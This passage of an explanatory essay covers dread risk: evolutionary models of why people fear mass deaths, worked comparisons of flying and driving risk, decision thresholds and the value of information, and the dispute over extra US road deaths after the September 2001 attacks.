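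Their argument depends on populations growing by multiplication. As an invented example, suppose two genes each expose their carriers to an average death risk of 30 per cent per generation, and the survivors' births then multiply their numbers by 1.5. Carriers of gene A die separately, so 30 per cent die in every generation. Carriers of gene B die together, 60 per cent in every second generation and none in between. Gene A grows by 5 per cent a generation, since 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. Gene B shrinks by 10 per cent every two generations, since 0.4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.9. Gene A therefore spreads while gene B dies out, even though their carriers face the same average risk.

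McNamara and colleagues calculate how much more a shared risk counts. Let p be the share of a gene's carriers that a disaster kills. The number of carriers falls from N to (1−p)N, so its logarithm, which measures long-run growth, falls by −ln(1−p). If the same number of deaths came separately, they would lower the logarithm by only p. Dividing one by the other gives the inflation factor:

α = −ln(1−p)/p

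| Share of carriers killed, p | Inflation factor, α |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 |
| 10% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 1.19 |
| 60% | 1.53 |
| 90% | 2.56 |

Suppose a disaster strikes every 20 years on average and kills 60 per cent of a gene's carriers. The average death rate from it is 3 per cent a year, but it slows the gene's spread as much as a risk of about 4.6 per cent a year that strikes carriers independently. Selection should therefore favour people who treat the shared risk as about one and a half times its actual size. The factor is close to 1 unless the disaster kills a large share of the carriers.

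### The travel model

McNamara and colleagues then apply the formula to a choice between car and plane. Now p is the chance that a carrier of the gene takes the plane on any given trip. A driver dies with probability μ, independently of other drivers. The plane crashes with probability λ and kills everyone who flew that day. A proportion p of the carriers are on board, so p is also the proportion of carriers that a crash kills.

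If R is the rate at which carriers pass on the gene, its long-run growth rate is

r(p) = R − (1−p)μ + λ ln(1−p)

The middle term is the loss from car deaths, and the last is the loss from crashes. Differentiating with respect to p shows what happens when carriers fly slightly more often:

dr/dp = μ − λ/(1−p)

More flying saves car deaths at the rate μ. The loss from crashes rises at the rate λ/(1−p), which gets larger as fewer carriers remain on the ground to survive one. Growth is fastest where the two are equal, so the favoured chance of flying is

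p* = 1 − λ/μ

If planes are no safer than cars, the favoured gene makes its carriers always drive. If planes are ten times safer, λ/μ is 0.1 and p* is 0.9, so carriers still go by car one trip in ten. Their death rate per trip has two parts:

- by car, 0.1 × μ = 0.1 × 10λ = λ
- by plane, 0.9 × λ = 0.9λ

People who always fly, the safer option, die at the rate λ. Carriers of the favoured gene die at a total rate of 1.9λ, or 1.9 times as often. In general the ratio is 2 − λ/μ, which approaches 2 as planes become safer. A gene that made everyone fly every time would minimise deaths, but the first crash would eliminate it.

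The model does not justify refusing to fly. The gene favoured in the model makes people fly nine times in ten, and someone who always drove would be ten times as likely to die as someone who always flew.

The case for taking even one trip in ten by car assumes that all the carriers who fly on a given day are on the same plane. If they were spread evenly over ten planes that crashed independently, the loss from more flying would rise at the rate λ/(1−p/10), which is at most λ/0.9. Selection would then favor a gene for always flying whenever planes were more than about 1.1 times as safe as cars. Modern passengers are spread over thousands of flights, so a crash kills a tiny fraction of the people who share any common gene.

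McNamara and colleagues draw the same conclusion about modern air travel, writing that avoiding planes "does not make evolutionary sense" today unless the traveller is with a substantial proportion of close kin, and that anyone else should prefer the safer option. They suggest that people judge the risk by feelings that selection probably shaped, and that these feelings can make their estimates inaccurate. In the University of Exeter press release *Scientists find evolutionary explanation for "irrational" Dread Risk behaviour*, McNamara goes further, saying that people are likely to have an evolved bias against rare mass deaths however well informed they are. The model assumes that people inherit their travel behaviour, so it cannot show whether information would change it.

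Even where travelling with relatives does put shared genes at greater risk, a traveller also has reasons not to let that decide her choice. Her own chance of dying is the same whether they travel together or separately. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) quotes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling in which a family of four must fly and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person has a one in four chance of dying however they split up. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three in four chance that nobody dies, and almost no chance that anyone is left to mourn. Schelling thought they should fly together. A rare gene carried only by those four would be more likely to survive if they split up, since three carriers would always survive.

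### A rival explanation

Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, had already argued that dreading mass deaths is reasonable, for a different reason. When a disaster kills young people, the children they would have had are never born. Bodemer and colleagues therefore compared dangers by people-years, the total number of years that members of a population live.

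Their simplest example has 40 people, ten in each of four age groups: children, young adults, older adults and the elderly. At each step every group moves up one place, the elderly die, and each young adult has one child. If a disaster kills five young adults at the first step, the population falls to 35 and then to 30, where it stays. If a disease kills one young adult at each of five steps, the population falls gradually and reaches 30 at the sixth:

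| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the disaster | 35 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| During and after the disease | 39 | 37 | 35 | 33 | 31 | 30 |

The differences add up to 20, which Bodemer and colleagues count as 20 people-years, although each step is a whole generation. They found the same pattern in larger simulations. In one, a population of 160 lost half of an age group either at once or over ten years. The sudden loss usually removed more people-years, especially when those who died were children or young adults. When they were older, the difference was smaller and sometimes reversed.

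In the 40-person example, the whole difference comes from timing. The disaster kills everyone at the start of the period, while the disease kills its average victim two steps later. If the disaster struck at the third step, in the middle of the disease's five, each danger would remove 35 person-steps by the sixth step and leave the same population afterwards. Early deaths therefore remove more future life than late ones, whether or not people die together.

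McNamara and colleagues agree that evolution should make some kinds of death count for more than others, but they reject people-years as the measure because the total depends on how long one keeps counting and the analysis leaves out how often disasters happen. Their main objection is that the analysis also leaves out genes. Selection changes how common a gene is, but a disaster that kills the fearful and the fearless in equal proportions shrinks the population without changing the share of either. Bodemer and colleagues do include people's ages, which the newer model leaves out. They say they can only speculate about where the fear comes from, which their study was not designed to explain.

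### Evidence beyond the models

McNamara's explanation works only if past disasters often killed many carriers of a gene at once. *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history* (Gurven and Davison, 2019) offers indirect support. It examines ten small-scale societies of foragers, farmers and herders, whose populations grew by an average of 1.6 per cent a year. Something must have held numbers down in the past, because even at 1 per cent a year, 100 people would grow to today's world population in under two thousand years. The paper's most realistic explanation combines periodic catastrophes with lower birth rates or higher death rates than these societies have now. To hold back the fast-growing groups on their own, catastrophes would have had to be more frequent and severe than any that anthropologists have recorded.

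This makes mass deaths in prehistory likely but gives little indication of their size. The population model in *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul* (Sahul was the landmass that joined Australia and New Guinea) assumes that each generation has a 14 per cent chance of a catastrophe, which kills half the people in an area on average. When half the people die, α is 1.39. If the model's assumption is roughly right, selection favoured treating a shared danger as about 40 per cent worse than it was. That bias is far too small to explain never flying if planes are ten times safer than cars.

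The bias would be even smaller if people often moved between bands. Carriers of a rare gene are mostly relatives, so a flood that destroys one band would destroy most copies of the gene if the carriers had stayed together, but only a few if they had scattered among many bands. Present-day hunter-gatherers often move between bands, which counts against the model. McNamara and colleagues reply that neighbouring bands share the same weather, so a drought could still strike most carriers together.

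In *The Risks We Dread*, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012) proposed that fear peaks at the number of deaths that would wipe out a typical circle of family, friends and colleagues. In the first of nine experiments, 83 Spanish students read that an unknown disease would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and rated their fear from 0 to 10. Those told 100 rated their fear 1.4 points higher than those told 10, but those told 1,000 were no more afraid than those told 100. The same pattern appeared in other samples and for other disasters. People expected to be more upset at losing 1,000 euros than 100, so the pattern was not due to a general insensitivity to large numbers.

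This fits a history in which losing about 100 people meant losing everyone. But in a later experiment, the size of participants' social circles hardly predicted the number of deaths that would frighten them most. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero considered whether 100 is the largest group that people can easily picture, but thought this unlikely because people today often encounter larger groups. Every scenario involved people dying together, so the experiments could not show whether people fear deaths that happen together more than the same number of separate deaths.

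Most studies that did make this comparison found the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from experiments in which people chose between policies affecting others' lives. Many offered a choice between a certain number of deaths and a gamble between none and many, with the same average number of deaths. People tended to choose the gamble, accepting the possible catastrophe, in 13 of the results and to avoid it in three. The other three were mixed. In a famous problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72 per cent chose the certain option when the wording emphasised lives saved, and 78 per cent chose the gamble when it emphasised deaths. These were imaginary choices for other people, so they are weak evidence of how people decide whether to board a plane themselves. But they are evidence against the idea that everyone has a steady aversion to mass death that evolution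 could explain.

### Avoiding a convenient story

Several stories can explain the same fear. Ben Iannotta, a former editor of the magazine *Aerospace America*, suggests that flying frightens some people more than fast driving because our ancestors never travelled at speed, so they would have gained nothing from fearing it. He calls a related idea, that this history helps to explain weaker safety standards for cars, "just a hunch". People could equally fear planes because they fear heights, or because whole families once died in floods.

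Bostrom and colleagues recommend working out what each plausible story implies for the decision. If they all favour going ahead, there is no need to choose between them. If they disagree, the person has to weigh how probable each is, look for more information or leave things as they are. The stories about the fear of flying all favour going ahead. Whether they trace the fear to heights, floods or the news, none gives a reason to think that today's planes are likely to crash.

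Explaining an evolved trait by a single function can mislead. Even if our ancestors slept to save energy, plentiful food doesn't mean we can safely sleep less, because sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, and cutting it may damage those. It would be a similar mistake to assume that the fear of heights exists only to keep people away from edges, and so ignore it on a ladder, where it may also be a sign of real unsteadiness.

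The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan have criticised the test for assuming that evolution produces the best possible design. Bostrom and colleagues reply that it looks for places where evolution falls short, and that overrating evolution would only make the test too cautious. But too much caution can also do harm. Someone who keeps a fear of flying because no explanation of its origin seems certain may miss years of family visits.

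A commenter under the online essay, who had spent half a master's thesis on the test, objected that it looks at a trait's history instead of how the trait works now. Bostrom and Sandberg partly allow for this by accepting that good evidence from past use can justify going ahead without an evolutionary explanation. For fears, such evidence is often easier to get than the evolutionary history. The Skywalk's load tests and its record of earlier visitors would be just as reassuring if nobody knew why people fear heights.

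## Working out the risk with better information

The history of a fear can suggest that it is out of date, but it does not give the chance of dying on a particular flight or of falling off a particular roof. That takes figures, and people who look up figures can still go wrong by comparing the wrong things. It helps to work in this order:

1. Name the real alternatives. Someone who refuses a flight usually drives, so the comparison is with the risk of driving and not with zero.
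2. Choose the group of cases to learn from and the unit of exposure, such as a flight, a mile or a day's work.
3. Find the base rate for that group.
4. Adjust it for features of this case that are known to change the risk.
5. Set the result against the other costs, including time, injury and distress.
6. Compare the probability with the response threshold, which is the cost of responding divided by the cost of the harm.

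### Eight hundred kilometres by air or by road

Suppose an American who is afraid of flying has decided to visit a town 800 km (500 miles) away. If she doesn't fly, she will drive.

She wants to know her chance of dying if she boards the plane, so the risk should be measured per boarding. According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, the statistician Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022. They also sorted countries into three groups by safety record. The risk was about 1 in 80 million in each of the two safer groups, the first of which includes the United States.

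That figure is based on very few accidents. Of the 153 passengers who died in the two safer groups, 123 were on one China Eastern flight in 2022. A second crash of that size would have raised the risk to about 1 in 44 million, so the estimate could easily be out by a factor of two.

Aero Corner's *Most Plane Crash Deaths in America Don't Happen on Airlines* reproduces later figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association, which put the risk per million flights worldwide at 0.06 in 2024 and 0.17 in 2025. The risk nearly tripled in one year mostly because crashes are so rare that a few make a large difference. The average for 2021 to 2025 was 0.12, or 1 in 8.3 million. For American airlines alone, Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, reported in May 2026 one death per 90.9 billion passenger miles. Over 500 miles, that comes to 1 in 180 million. To be cautious, the traveller can use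 the higher estimate of 1 in 80 million.

The newest official figures for road deaths come from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates that crashes killed 16,750 people in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 1.12 for the same months. The Council counts deaths up to a year after the incident and includes some that did not happen in traffic, while NHTSA counts only traffic deaths within 30 days, according to the Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates*.

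Neither rate is the traveller's own risk, because both include pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, and that 17,705 of them were drivers, not counting motorcyclists. Since nearly every vehicle mile has one such driver, the driver's own risk is about 1.10 × 17,705/36,640, or 0.53 deaths per 100 million miles. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* gives the same figure per 100 million passenger miles for people in cars and trucks in 2023.

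Driving 500 miles at that rate carries a risk of about 1 in 380,000, roughly 210 times the risk of the flight. But if the traveller has to drive 60 miles on ordinary roads to get to and from the airports, that adds about 25 times the risk of the flight. The whole journey by air then carries a risk of about 1 in 3 million, which is still only an eighth of the risk of driving all the way.

### Distance, driver and road

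The national death rate for driving includes drunk drivers on country roads at night, so it may not reflect a particular traveller's risk. NHTSA's monthly rates for 2025 averaged about 0.66 deaths per 100 million miles on rural interstates, which is 0.6 times the national rate, and 1.8 on rural arterials (the other main roads outside towns), which is 1.6 times the national rate.

Seat belts matter even more. Of the 20,490 people who died in passenger vehicles in 2025, 9,546 were not wearing one. If nine travellers in ten wear a belt, belted travellers have about 0.6 times the average risk of dying and unbelted travellers about 4.7 times. Part of that gap must come from other habits, since people who don't wear a belt may also drive faster or drunk. The adjustments also overlap, so multiplying them, as in the table, probably exaggerates the differences between drivers.

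| Journey | Deaths per 100 million journeys | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nonstop flight, safer countries | 1.25 | 1 in 80 million |
| The same trip with one change of plane | 2.5 | 1 in 40 million |
| Nonstop flight, world average for 2018–22 | 7.3 | 1 in 13.7 million |
| Nonstop flight, safer countries, plus 60 miles of driving | 33 | 1 in 3 million |
| 500 miles by rural interstate, with a belt | 95 | 1 in 1.1 million |
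| 500 miles, average driver and road | 265 | 1 in 380,000 |
| 500 miles by rural arterial, without a belt | 2,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

Even a belted driver on the interstate runs about three times the risk of an air traveller, including the traveller's drives to and from the airport. The driver could narrow the gap by driving sober, rested and in daylight. Her belief that she is a good driver is a weaker reason to lower the figure, since 46 per cent of the deaths in 2025 were in crashes involving more than one vehicle, where someone else may have made the mistake.

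Whether flying or driving is safer depends on distance, because the risk of driving grows with every mile while the risk of a flight hardly changes. On these figures, one flight is as dangerous as about 2.4 miles of average driving. If the airport drives add up to 60 miles, flying is safer only for towns more than about 62 miles away by similar roads, or about 100 miles away by rural interstate. A 2,500-mile drive carries a risk of 1 in 75,000, while the risk of the nonstop flight is still about 1 in 80 million.

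### Why "per mile" and "per trip" can disagree

In *Measure for Measure* (2007), Barnett compared nine ways of measuring the safety of flying and found most of them misleading for a passenger. Of the 15 scheduled domestic jet flights in the United States that had fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006, only one got into trouble at cruising altitude. The others got into trouble during take-off and climb or descent and landing, which every flight goes through once, whatever its length. The 15 flights were also shorter than average, at 626 miles compared with about 750 for all domestic jet flights.

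Flying from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is therefore about three times as risky as flying nonstop, although the distance is almost the same. A rate per mile hides this difference. Embry-Riddle's rate also makes a 2,500-mile flight seem five times as dangerous as a 500-mile one, when the risk is about the same.

A rate per mile is sensible for cars, because the danger on a given road builds up with distance, but it causes trouble when someone compares driving with flying. Per mile, flying in the United States is about 480 times safer than driving. Per trip, it is only about four times safer if the car trip is a ten-mile errand. For the 500-mile journey, flying is 210 times safer counting only the flight and eight times safer door to door. Embry-Riddle's researchers likewise advise matching the measure to the question, and travellers are asking about a whole journey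 between two places.

### Costs and the threshold

A table of deaths leaves out injuries, which are more common. USAFacts reports that injuries in cars and trucks have fallen to 42 per 100 million passenger miles. Over 500 miles, that gives a driver about a 1 in 4,800 chance of being injured, roughly 80 times the chance of dying.

Suppose the traveller would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, which amounts to treating death as a loss of $10 million, and treats an average injury as a loss of $100,000. The risk of the drive then costs her about $27 for death and $21 for injury. If she flew instead, the risk of driving to and from the airports would cost her about $6. If driving the whole way also takes four hours longer and she values an hour at $20, avoiding the plane costs her about $122 in all, assuming fuel and fares cancel out.

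Her threshold is therefore $122 divided by $10 million, or about 1 in 82,000. She should avoid the plane if she thinks its chance of crashing and killing her is higher than that. The best estimate is about a thousand times lower, so the decision would be the same even if the figures were quite inaccurate. The margin is smaller when she allows for the chance that the whole calculation is wrong.

The calculation should also include her distress. If she would pay $100 to be spared the dread of the flight, avoiding the flight costs her a net $22, and the threshold drops to about 1 in 450,000. She should still fly. If the dread is as bad as losing $150, she does better to drive, whatever the chance of a crash. That choice would be reasonable, but she would be making it because of the dread rather than the danger, and she would face it again on every later trip unless the dread eased.

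### A shape on the path

A walker who has seen a winding shape on the path ahead can go through the same steps, except that the details of the case are now the main source of information. Suppose that 1 in 200 winding shapes on this path is a snake. (All figures in this example are invented.) The odds of a snake are 1 to 199 before the walker looks any closer. Each new clue then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, as the loudness of a noise did for the impala.

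- The shape has a regular pattern. So do 60 per cent of the snakes seen from this distance and 3 per cent of the sticks, a ratio of 20. The odds become 20 to 199, a 9 per cent chance of a snake.
- The walker tosses a pebble near it and it stays still. Sticks always do, and so do 70 per cent of snakes, a ratio of 0.7. The chance falls only to 6.6 per cent.
- Through a phone's zoom the walker sees what looks like a snapped end with bare wood. That is visible on 99 per cent of sticks and seems to be there on 1 per cent of snakes, a ratio of about 0.01. The chance is now about 1 in 1,400.

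The pebble barely changed the odds because snakes often keep still too, although most people would find it reassuring. The pattern was strong evidence of a snake, but the shape was still ten times as likely to be a stick because sticks are so much more common. In a city park where only 1 winding shape in 100,000 is a snake, the same pattern would raise the chance to only about 1 in 5,000.

The multiplication is valid only if each clue adds information that the others don't. A walker who notices the pattern and then decides that the shape "looks like a snake" because of that pattern has one piece of evidence and should not count it twice.

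Whether a 1 in 1,400 chance is small enough depends on what the walker wants to do. If a bite, with treatment, is as bad as losing 100 hours, a two-second detour is worth making whenever the chance is above 1 in 180,000, so the walker should still go round the shape. If the walker wants firewood and would need ten minutes to find another stick, the threshold for leaving the shape alone rises to 1 in 600. Picking it up is therefore reasonable after the look through the zoom, though it wasn't before.

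### A roof without a guardrail

The figures can also support the fear. Roofing Contractor, a trade magazine, reports 51.8 deaths per 100,000 full-time roofing workers in 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) gives a rate of 3.5 for all workers that year. Falls, slips and trips killed 90 of the 105 roofers who died at work in 2022, as Roofing Contractor reported earlier. Someone has to mend the roof either way, so a roofer who feels uneasy near an open edge might compare doing the job with and without a harness.

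If falls account for the same share of deaths in other years, they kill about 44 in 100,000 roofers per year of full-time work. Over 250 working days, that is about 1.8 deaths per million days, the same risk as driving about 330 miles or taking 140 flights. Over a thirty-year career, this small daily risk adds up to about a 1 in 75 chance of dying from a fall.

Suppose the harness takes 20 minutes to put on and anchor, which is worth $10 of the roofer's time, and prevents 80 per cent of fatal falls. If we again value preventing a death at $10 million, wearing the harness is worthwhile when the chance of a fatal fall without it exceeds 1.25 in a million per day. The average risk is above that, even though it includes days when roofers wore harnesses. If they wore one half of the time, the risk on the other days would be about 3 in a million. Counting nonfatal injuries strengthens the case.

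So the unease is a good guide here, and worth keeping even if years of safe work have dulled it. But the roofer need not stay on the ground. American rules require fall protection for work more than 6 feet up, according to an official quoted in Roofing Contractor. With that protection in place, both the fear and the danger matter less to the decision.

### When it is worth looking something up

Information has value when it could change what a person does. Its value is how much having it before the decision lowers the expected loss, and for a simple choice the calculation takes only a few lines.

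Let a response cost 100 and prevent a harm of 10,000, and let p be the probability of danger. Without information, a person chooses whichever is cheaper on average, responding at a cost of 100 or doing nothing at an expected cost of 10,000p. The two are equal at p = 1 per cent, the threshold. With perfect information, the person responds only when the danger is real, at an expected cost of 100p. The value of perfect information is the difference:

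- below the threshold, 10,000p − 100p = 9,900p
- above the threshold, 100 − 100p

The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the value is highest where they meet, at the threshold. Below the threshold, information saves the person from a rare disaster, while above it, information saves the cost of needless responses, which is never more than 100. In general, if the response costs C and the harm costs H, the highest possible value is C × (1 − C/H), slightly less than the cost of one response.

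Real checks are imperfect, so the last column of the table shows the value of a check that detects 90 per cent of dangers and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe cases.

| Chance of danger | Expected cost without information | With perfect information | Value of perfect information | Value of the imperfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 99 | 79 |
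| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The imperfect check is worth a great deal at the threshold but nothing in the other two rows. When the chance of danger is 0.1 per cent, an alarm raises it to only 0.9 per cent, still too low to justify responding. When the chance is 50 per cent, an all-clear lowers it to 10 per cent, still too high to ignore. In both cases, the person would do the same thing whatever the result.

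The traveller can apply this to her own research. Suppose that before looking anything up, she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the risk of flying is 1 in 10,000 and a four-in-five chance that it is 1 in 80 million. Her average estimate is about 1 in 50,000, which is above her threshold of 1 in 82,000, so she would drive at a cost of $122. If she finds the base rate first, she will drive only if the risk turns out to be 1 in 10,000. Her expected cost then falls to about $25, so a few minutes' search is worth about $97 to her.

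Once she has looked up the risk and found that it is 1 in 80 million, she should stop researching, because even perfect knowledge of whether her plane will crash is worth only about 12 cents. Spending an evening comparing the accident records of aircraft types would waste her time and could leave her with several vivid crashes to remember.

### Common mistakes

The most common way to get a wrong answer from correct figures is to take them from the wrong group. Countries in Barnett and Reig Torra's third group had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as those in the first. But Barnett (2019) concludes that safety is very rarely a reason to prefer one airline to another on a given route, so a passenger flying to one of the riskier countries has little safety reason to pay extra for a Western airline. He compared airlines on the same routes between cities in the traditional First World and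 cities elsewhere from 2000 to 2015. The risk was 1 in 2 million on First World carriers and 1 in 2.5 million on the others, and there were too few crashes to tell these rates apart. The gap between countries comes from where and how airlines fly, and a passenger can't avoid it by choosing a different airline for the same trip.

The IATA figures cover scheduled and charter flights, but most deaths in American plane crashes happen outside the airlines. Estimating the risk of flying in a friend's light aircraft therefore requires a separate base rate.

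People can also mistake a share of deaths for a death rate. About 63 per cent of the people who died in passenger vehicles in 2025 were in ones at least ten years old. That may be a reason to buy a newer car, but we can't tell without knowing what share of miles people drive in vehicles that old. If it is also 63 per cent, older vehicles are no more dangerous per mile.

An average risk can be correct for a group but badly wrong for an unusual member of it. A retired man who clears his gutters twice a year spends far fewer hours on a roof than a professional, so his yearly risk may be lower, but each hour may be much more dangerous because he has no harness, little practice and worse balance than he used to have. Dividing deaths from roof falls by the number of homeowners would make the job look safe, since most homeowners never go up. The useful figure is deaths per hour on the roof among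 people like him. If nobody has published one, he does better to start from the roofers' hourly rate and raise it than to assume the job is safe.

Old data mislead when the danger has since changed. Flying has become about 39 times safer since the period from 1968 to 1977, when, according to MIT News, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings. Anyone who compared that old figure with today's road deaths would wrongly conclude that flying 500 miles is slightly more dangerous than driving it.

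A new hazard's record is too short to show how safe it is. Suppose a new type of aircraft has made 250,000 flights without a crash. If its true risk were as high as the traveller's threshold of 1 in 82,000, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of making that many flights safely. As a rule of thumb, n safe trials rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only risks above about 3/n. The clean record alone is not enough reason to trust the aircraft, but its certification tests and its similarity to older types may be.

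Finally, a base rate covers only the harms that someone chose to count. Barnett and Reig Torra's rate includes accidents and deliberate attacks. They separately estimated that Covid-19 spread on planes led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. In the American part of that estimate, most of those who died had not been on the plane but caught the virus from someone infected during air travel. A passenger in 2020 who wanted to know whether flying was safe needed an estimate like this more than the crash rate, and had to consider the risk to others as well as to herself.

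## What avoidance cost after terrorist attacks

If driving a long distance is many times as dangerous as flying it, road deaths should rise when fear leads enough people to drive instead of fly. This may have happened in the United States after 11 September 2001, when hijackers crashed four airliners and killed about 3,000 people. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer concluded that over the next year more Americans died on the roads because they avoided flying than had died aboard the four flights. This is the best-known evidence that acting on a fear can cause deaths. Later researchers mostly agree that people flew less, but they disagree about how many extra people died and why.

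### Gigerenzer's count

The argument depends on three claims: that Americans flew less, that some of them drove instead, and that more people died on the roads as a result. Gigerenzer (2004), in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, estimated 353 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, compared with the 256 people who died aboard the planes. Gigerenzer (2006) followed with a longer analysis, *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*.

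Airline passenger miles were 20 per cent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17 per cent lower in November and 12 per cent lower in December. Gigerenzer found that Americans drove 0.9 per cent more from January to August 2001 than in the same months of 2000. In the last three months of 2001 the year-on-year increase was 2.8 per cent. It was largest that quarter on rural interstates, the roads people were most likely to use instead of flying, where traffic rose by 5.2 per cent. The overall increase stayed near 3 per cent until September 2002.

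To estimate the extra deaths, Gigerenzer first calculated how many fatal crashes to expect each month. He took the average for that calendar month from 1996 to 2000, which ranged from about 2,500 in February to 3,500 in August, and added nine because the first eight months of 2001 had averaged nine more crashes a month than in those years. Fatal crashes exceeded the expected number in each of the twelve months from October 2001. The excess was 317 crashes by the end of 2001 and 1,188 in the following nine months, or 1,505 in all. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 deaths.

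The average excess was about 125 crashes a month. In the five earlier years, the largest departure from a month's average was typically about 115, so the excess in any one month might not have stood out. The evidence is that crashes were high for twelve months in a row. But neighbouring months are not independent, and a slow change in the economy or in how much people drive could also produce such a run.

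### Three times as many deaths from the same records

Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan of the University of Michigan projected road deaths for the last three months of 2001 from the change between the first eight months of 2000 and the same months of 2001. There were 1,018 more deaths than projected, an excess of 9 per cent, according to the university's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004). Economists who modelled monthly deaths found a similar number.

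| Estimate | Basis for the expected number | Period | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer, first | Same months of 1996–2000 | Oct–Dec 2001 | 353 |
| Gigerenzer, second | The same, plus nine crashes a month | Oct 2001–Sept 2002 | 1,595 |
| Sivak and Flannagan | Trend from 2000 to 2001 | Oct–Dec 2001 | 1,018 |
| Economists' model | Long-run trends, weather, road conditions | Oct–Dec 2001 | about 980 |

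Gigerenzer's and the Michigan researchers' estimates of extra road deaths for the same three months differ by 665, about 6 per cent of the deaths expected in a normal autumn. A small disagreement about that expected number therefore triples the estimated toll. One probable reason for the disagreement is that the last three months of 2000 were unusually safe, with deaths per mile 5.4 per cent lower than a year before. This lowers a projection that starts from 2000 but has less effect on a five-year average.

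The higher figure is also harder to attribute to people who gave up flying. Local roads accounted for 45 per cent of the increase in deaths that Sivak and Flannagan estimated. Rural interstates carried 4 per cent more traffic than expected but had only 1 per cent more deaths. Pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of the extra deaths. Sivak and Flannagan suspected that many people had replaced their flights, perhaps business trips, with family outings by car.

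*Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (American Scientist, 2003), an earlier article by the same two researchers, gives figures for a rough check. The ten large airlines they studied carried about 138 million passengers in an average quarter, and passenger numbers fell by 18 per cent in the last quarter of 2001, which means about 25 million fewer passengers. Driving the length of an average flight (1,157 km) on rural interstates killed about five drivers per million trips. If all the missing passengers had driven alone, about 125 of them would have died. Drivers account for about half of all road deaths, so the total might have been 250.

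That is most of Gigerenzer's 353 deaths but only a quarter of the 1,018. The true figure would be lower because some of those people must have stayed at home or shared a car. It would be higher to the extent that others took more dangerous roads. If air travel had stayed 18 per cent lower for a whole year, the same calculation would give about 1,000 deaths, still well short of 1,595. Unless most of the extra driving was on much more dangerous roads, switching from planes to cars can explain only part of the larger estimates.

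### Who died, and did people drive more?

These totals don't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. Oliver Kuss raised this objection in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a response to Gigerenzer's first paper. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a group. Flying could fall while driving and road deaths rose in the same month, even if the additional people killed were teenagers on their way to a party. Settling the question requires data on the individual deaths.

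*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) cites an analysis by Baron that found a larger rise in fatal accidents involving out-of-state drivers than in those involving local drivers. This is some evidence that people drove instead of flying, since drivers far from home are more likely to be on a trip that could have been a flight.

Su, Rothman and colleagues questioned whether Americans had driven more at all after the attacks. As Ayton and colleagues recount, driving grew by an average of 2.91 per cent a year between 1970 and 2004, so the 2.9 per cent increase at the end of 2001 was ordinary. On this reading, the odd period was early 2001, when growth was only 0.9 per cent. Su and colleagues found no statistically significant national rise in driving or road deaths. Road deaths and traffic citations involving alcohol or drugs did rise in the Northeast,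 where two of the three crash sites were. The researchers concluded that stress had made people drive worse. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* notes that people who lived closest to the attacks had more stress and anxiety in the following months.

Gigerenzer took the drop in the growth of miles driven to 0.5 per cent from October 2002 as a sign that driving had returned to normal. But that figure compares the second winter with the first, when people were supposedly driving more than usual, so a return to flying should have reduced the number of miles. Assuming normal growth of 0.9 per cent a year, driving was about 2 per cent above its expected level in the first winter and still about 1.6 per cent above it in the second. Fatal crashes, however, had returned to their usual number, so the extra deaths ended before the extra driving did.

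Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied to Su and colleagues in 2012 with driving figures for each state and Washington, D.C. Ayton and colleagues report that in the last three months of 2001, the average monthly increase over the previous year was 27.2 miles driven per inhabitant, compared with 9.9 miles for the same months in the five earlier years. There was no similar increase in the earlier months of 2001. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer also noted that Su and colleagues had tested for a national rise in driving with only nine monthly totals, so they had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

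Driving rose most in states with many miles of major highway per inhabitant. Distance from New York was a weaker predictor, and among highways only rural ones helped to predict the increase. Deaths then rose more in the states where driving had risen more. The correlation was 0.42, so differences in driving accounted for less than a fifth of the differences in deaths. The state figures make it more plausible that people switched from flying to driving, but they are still totals and do not fully resolve Kuss's objection.

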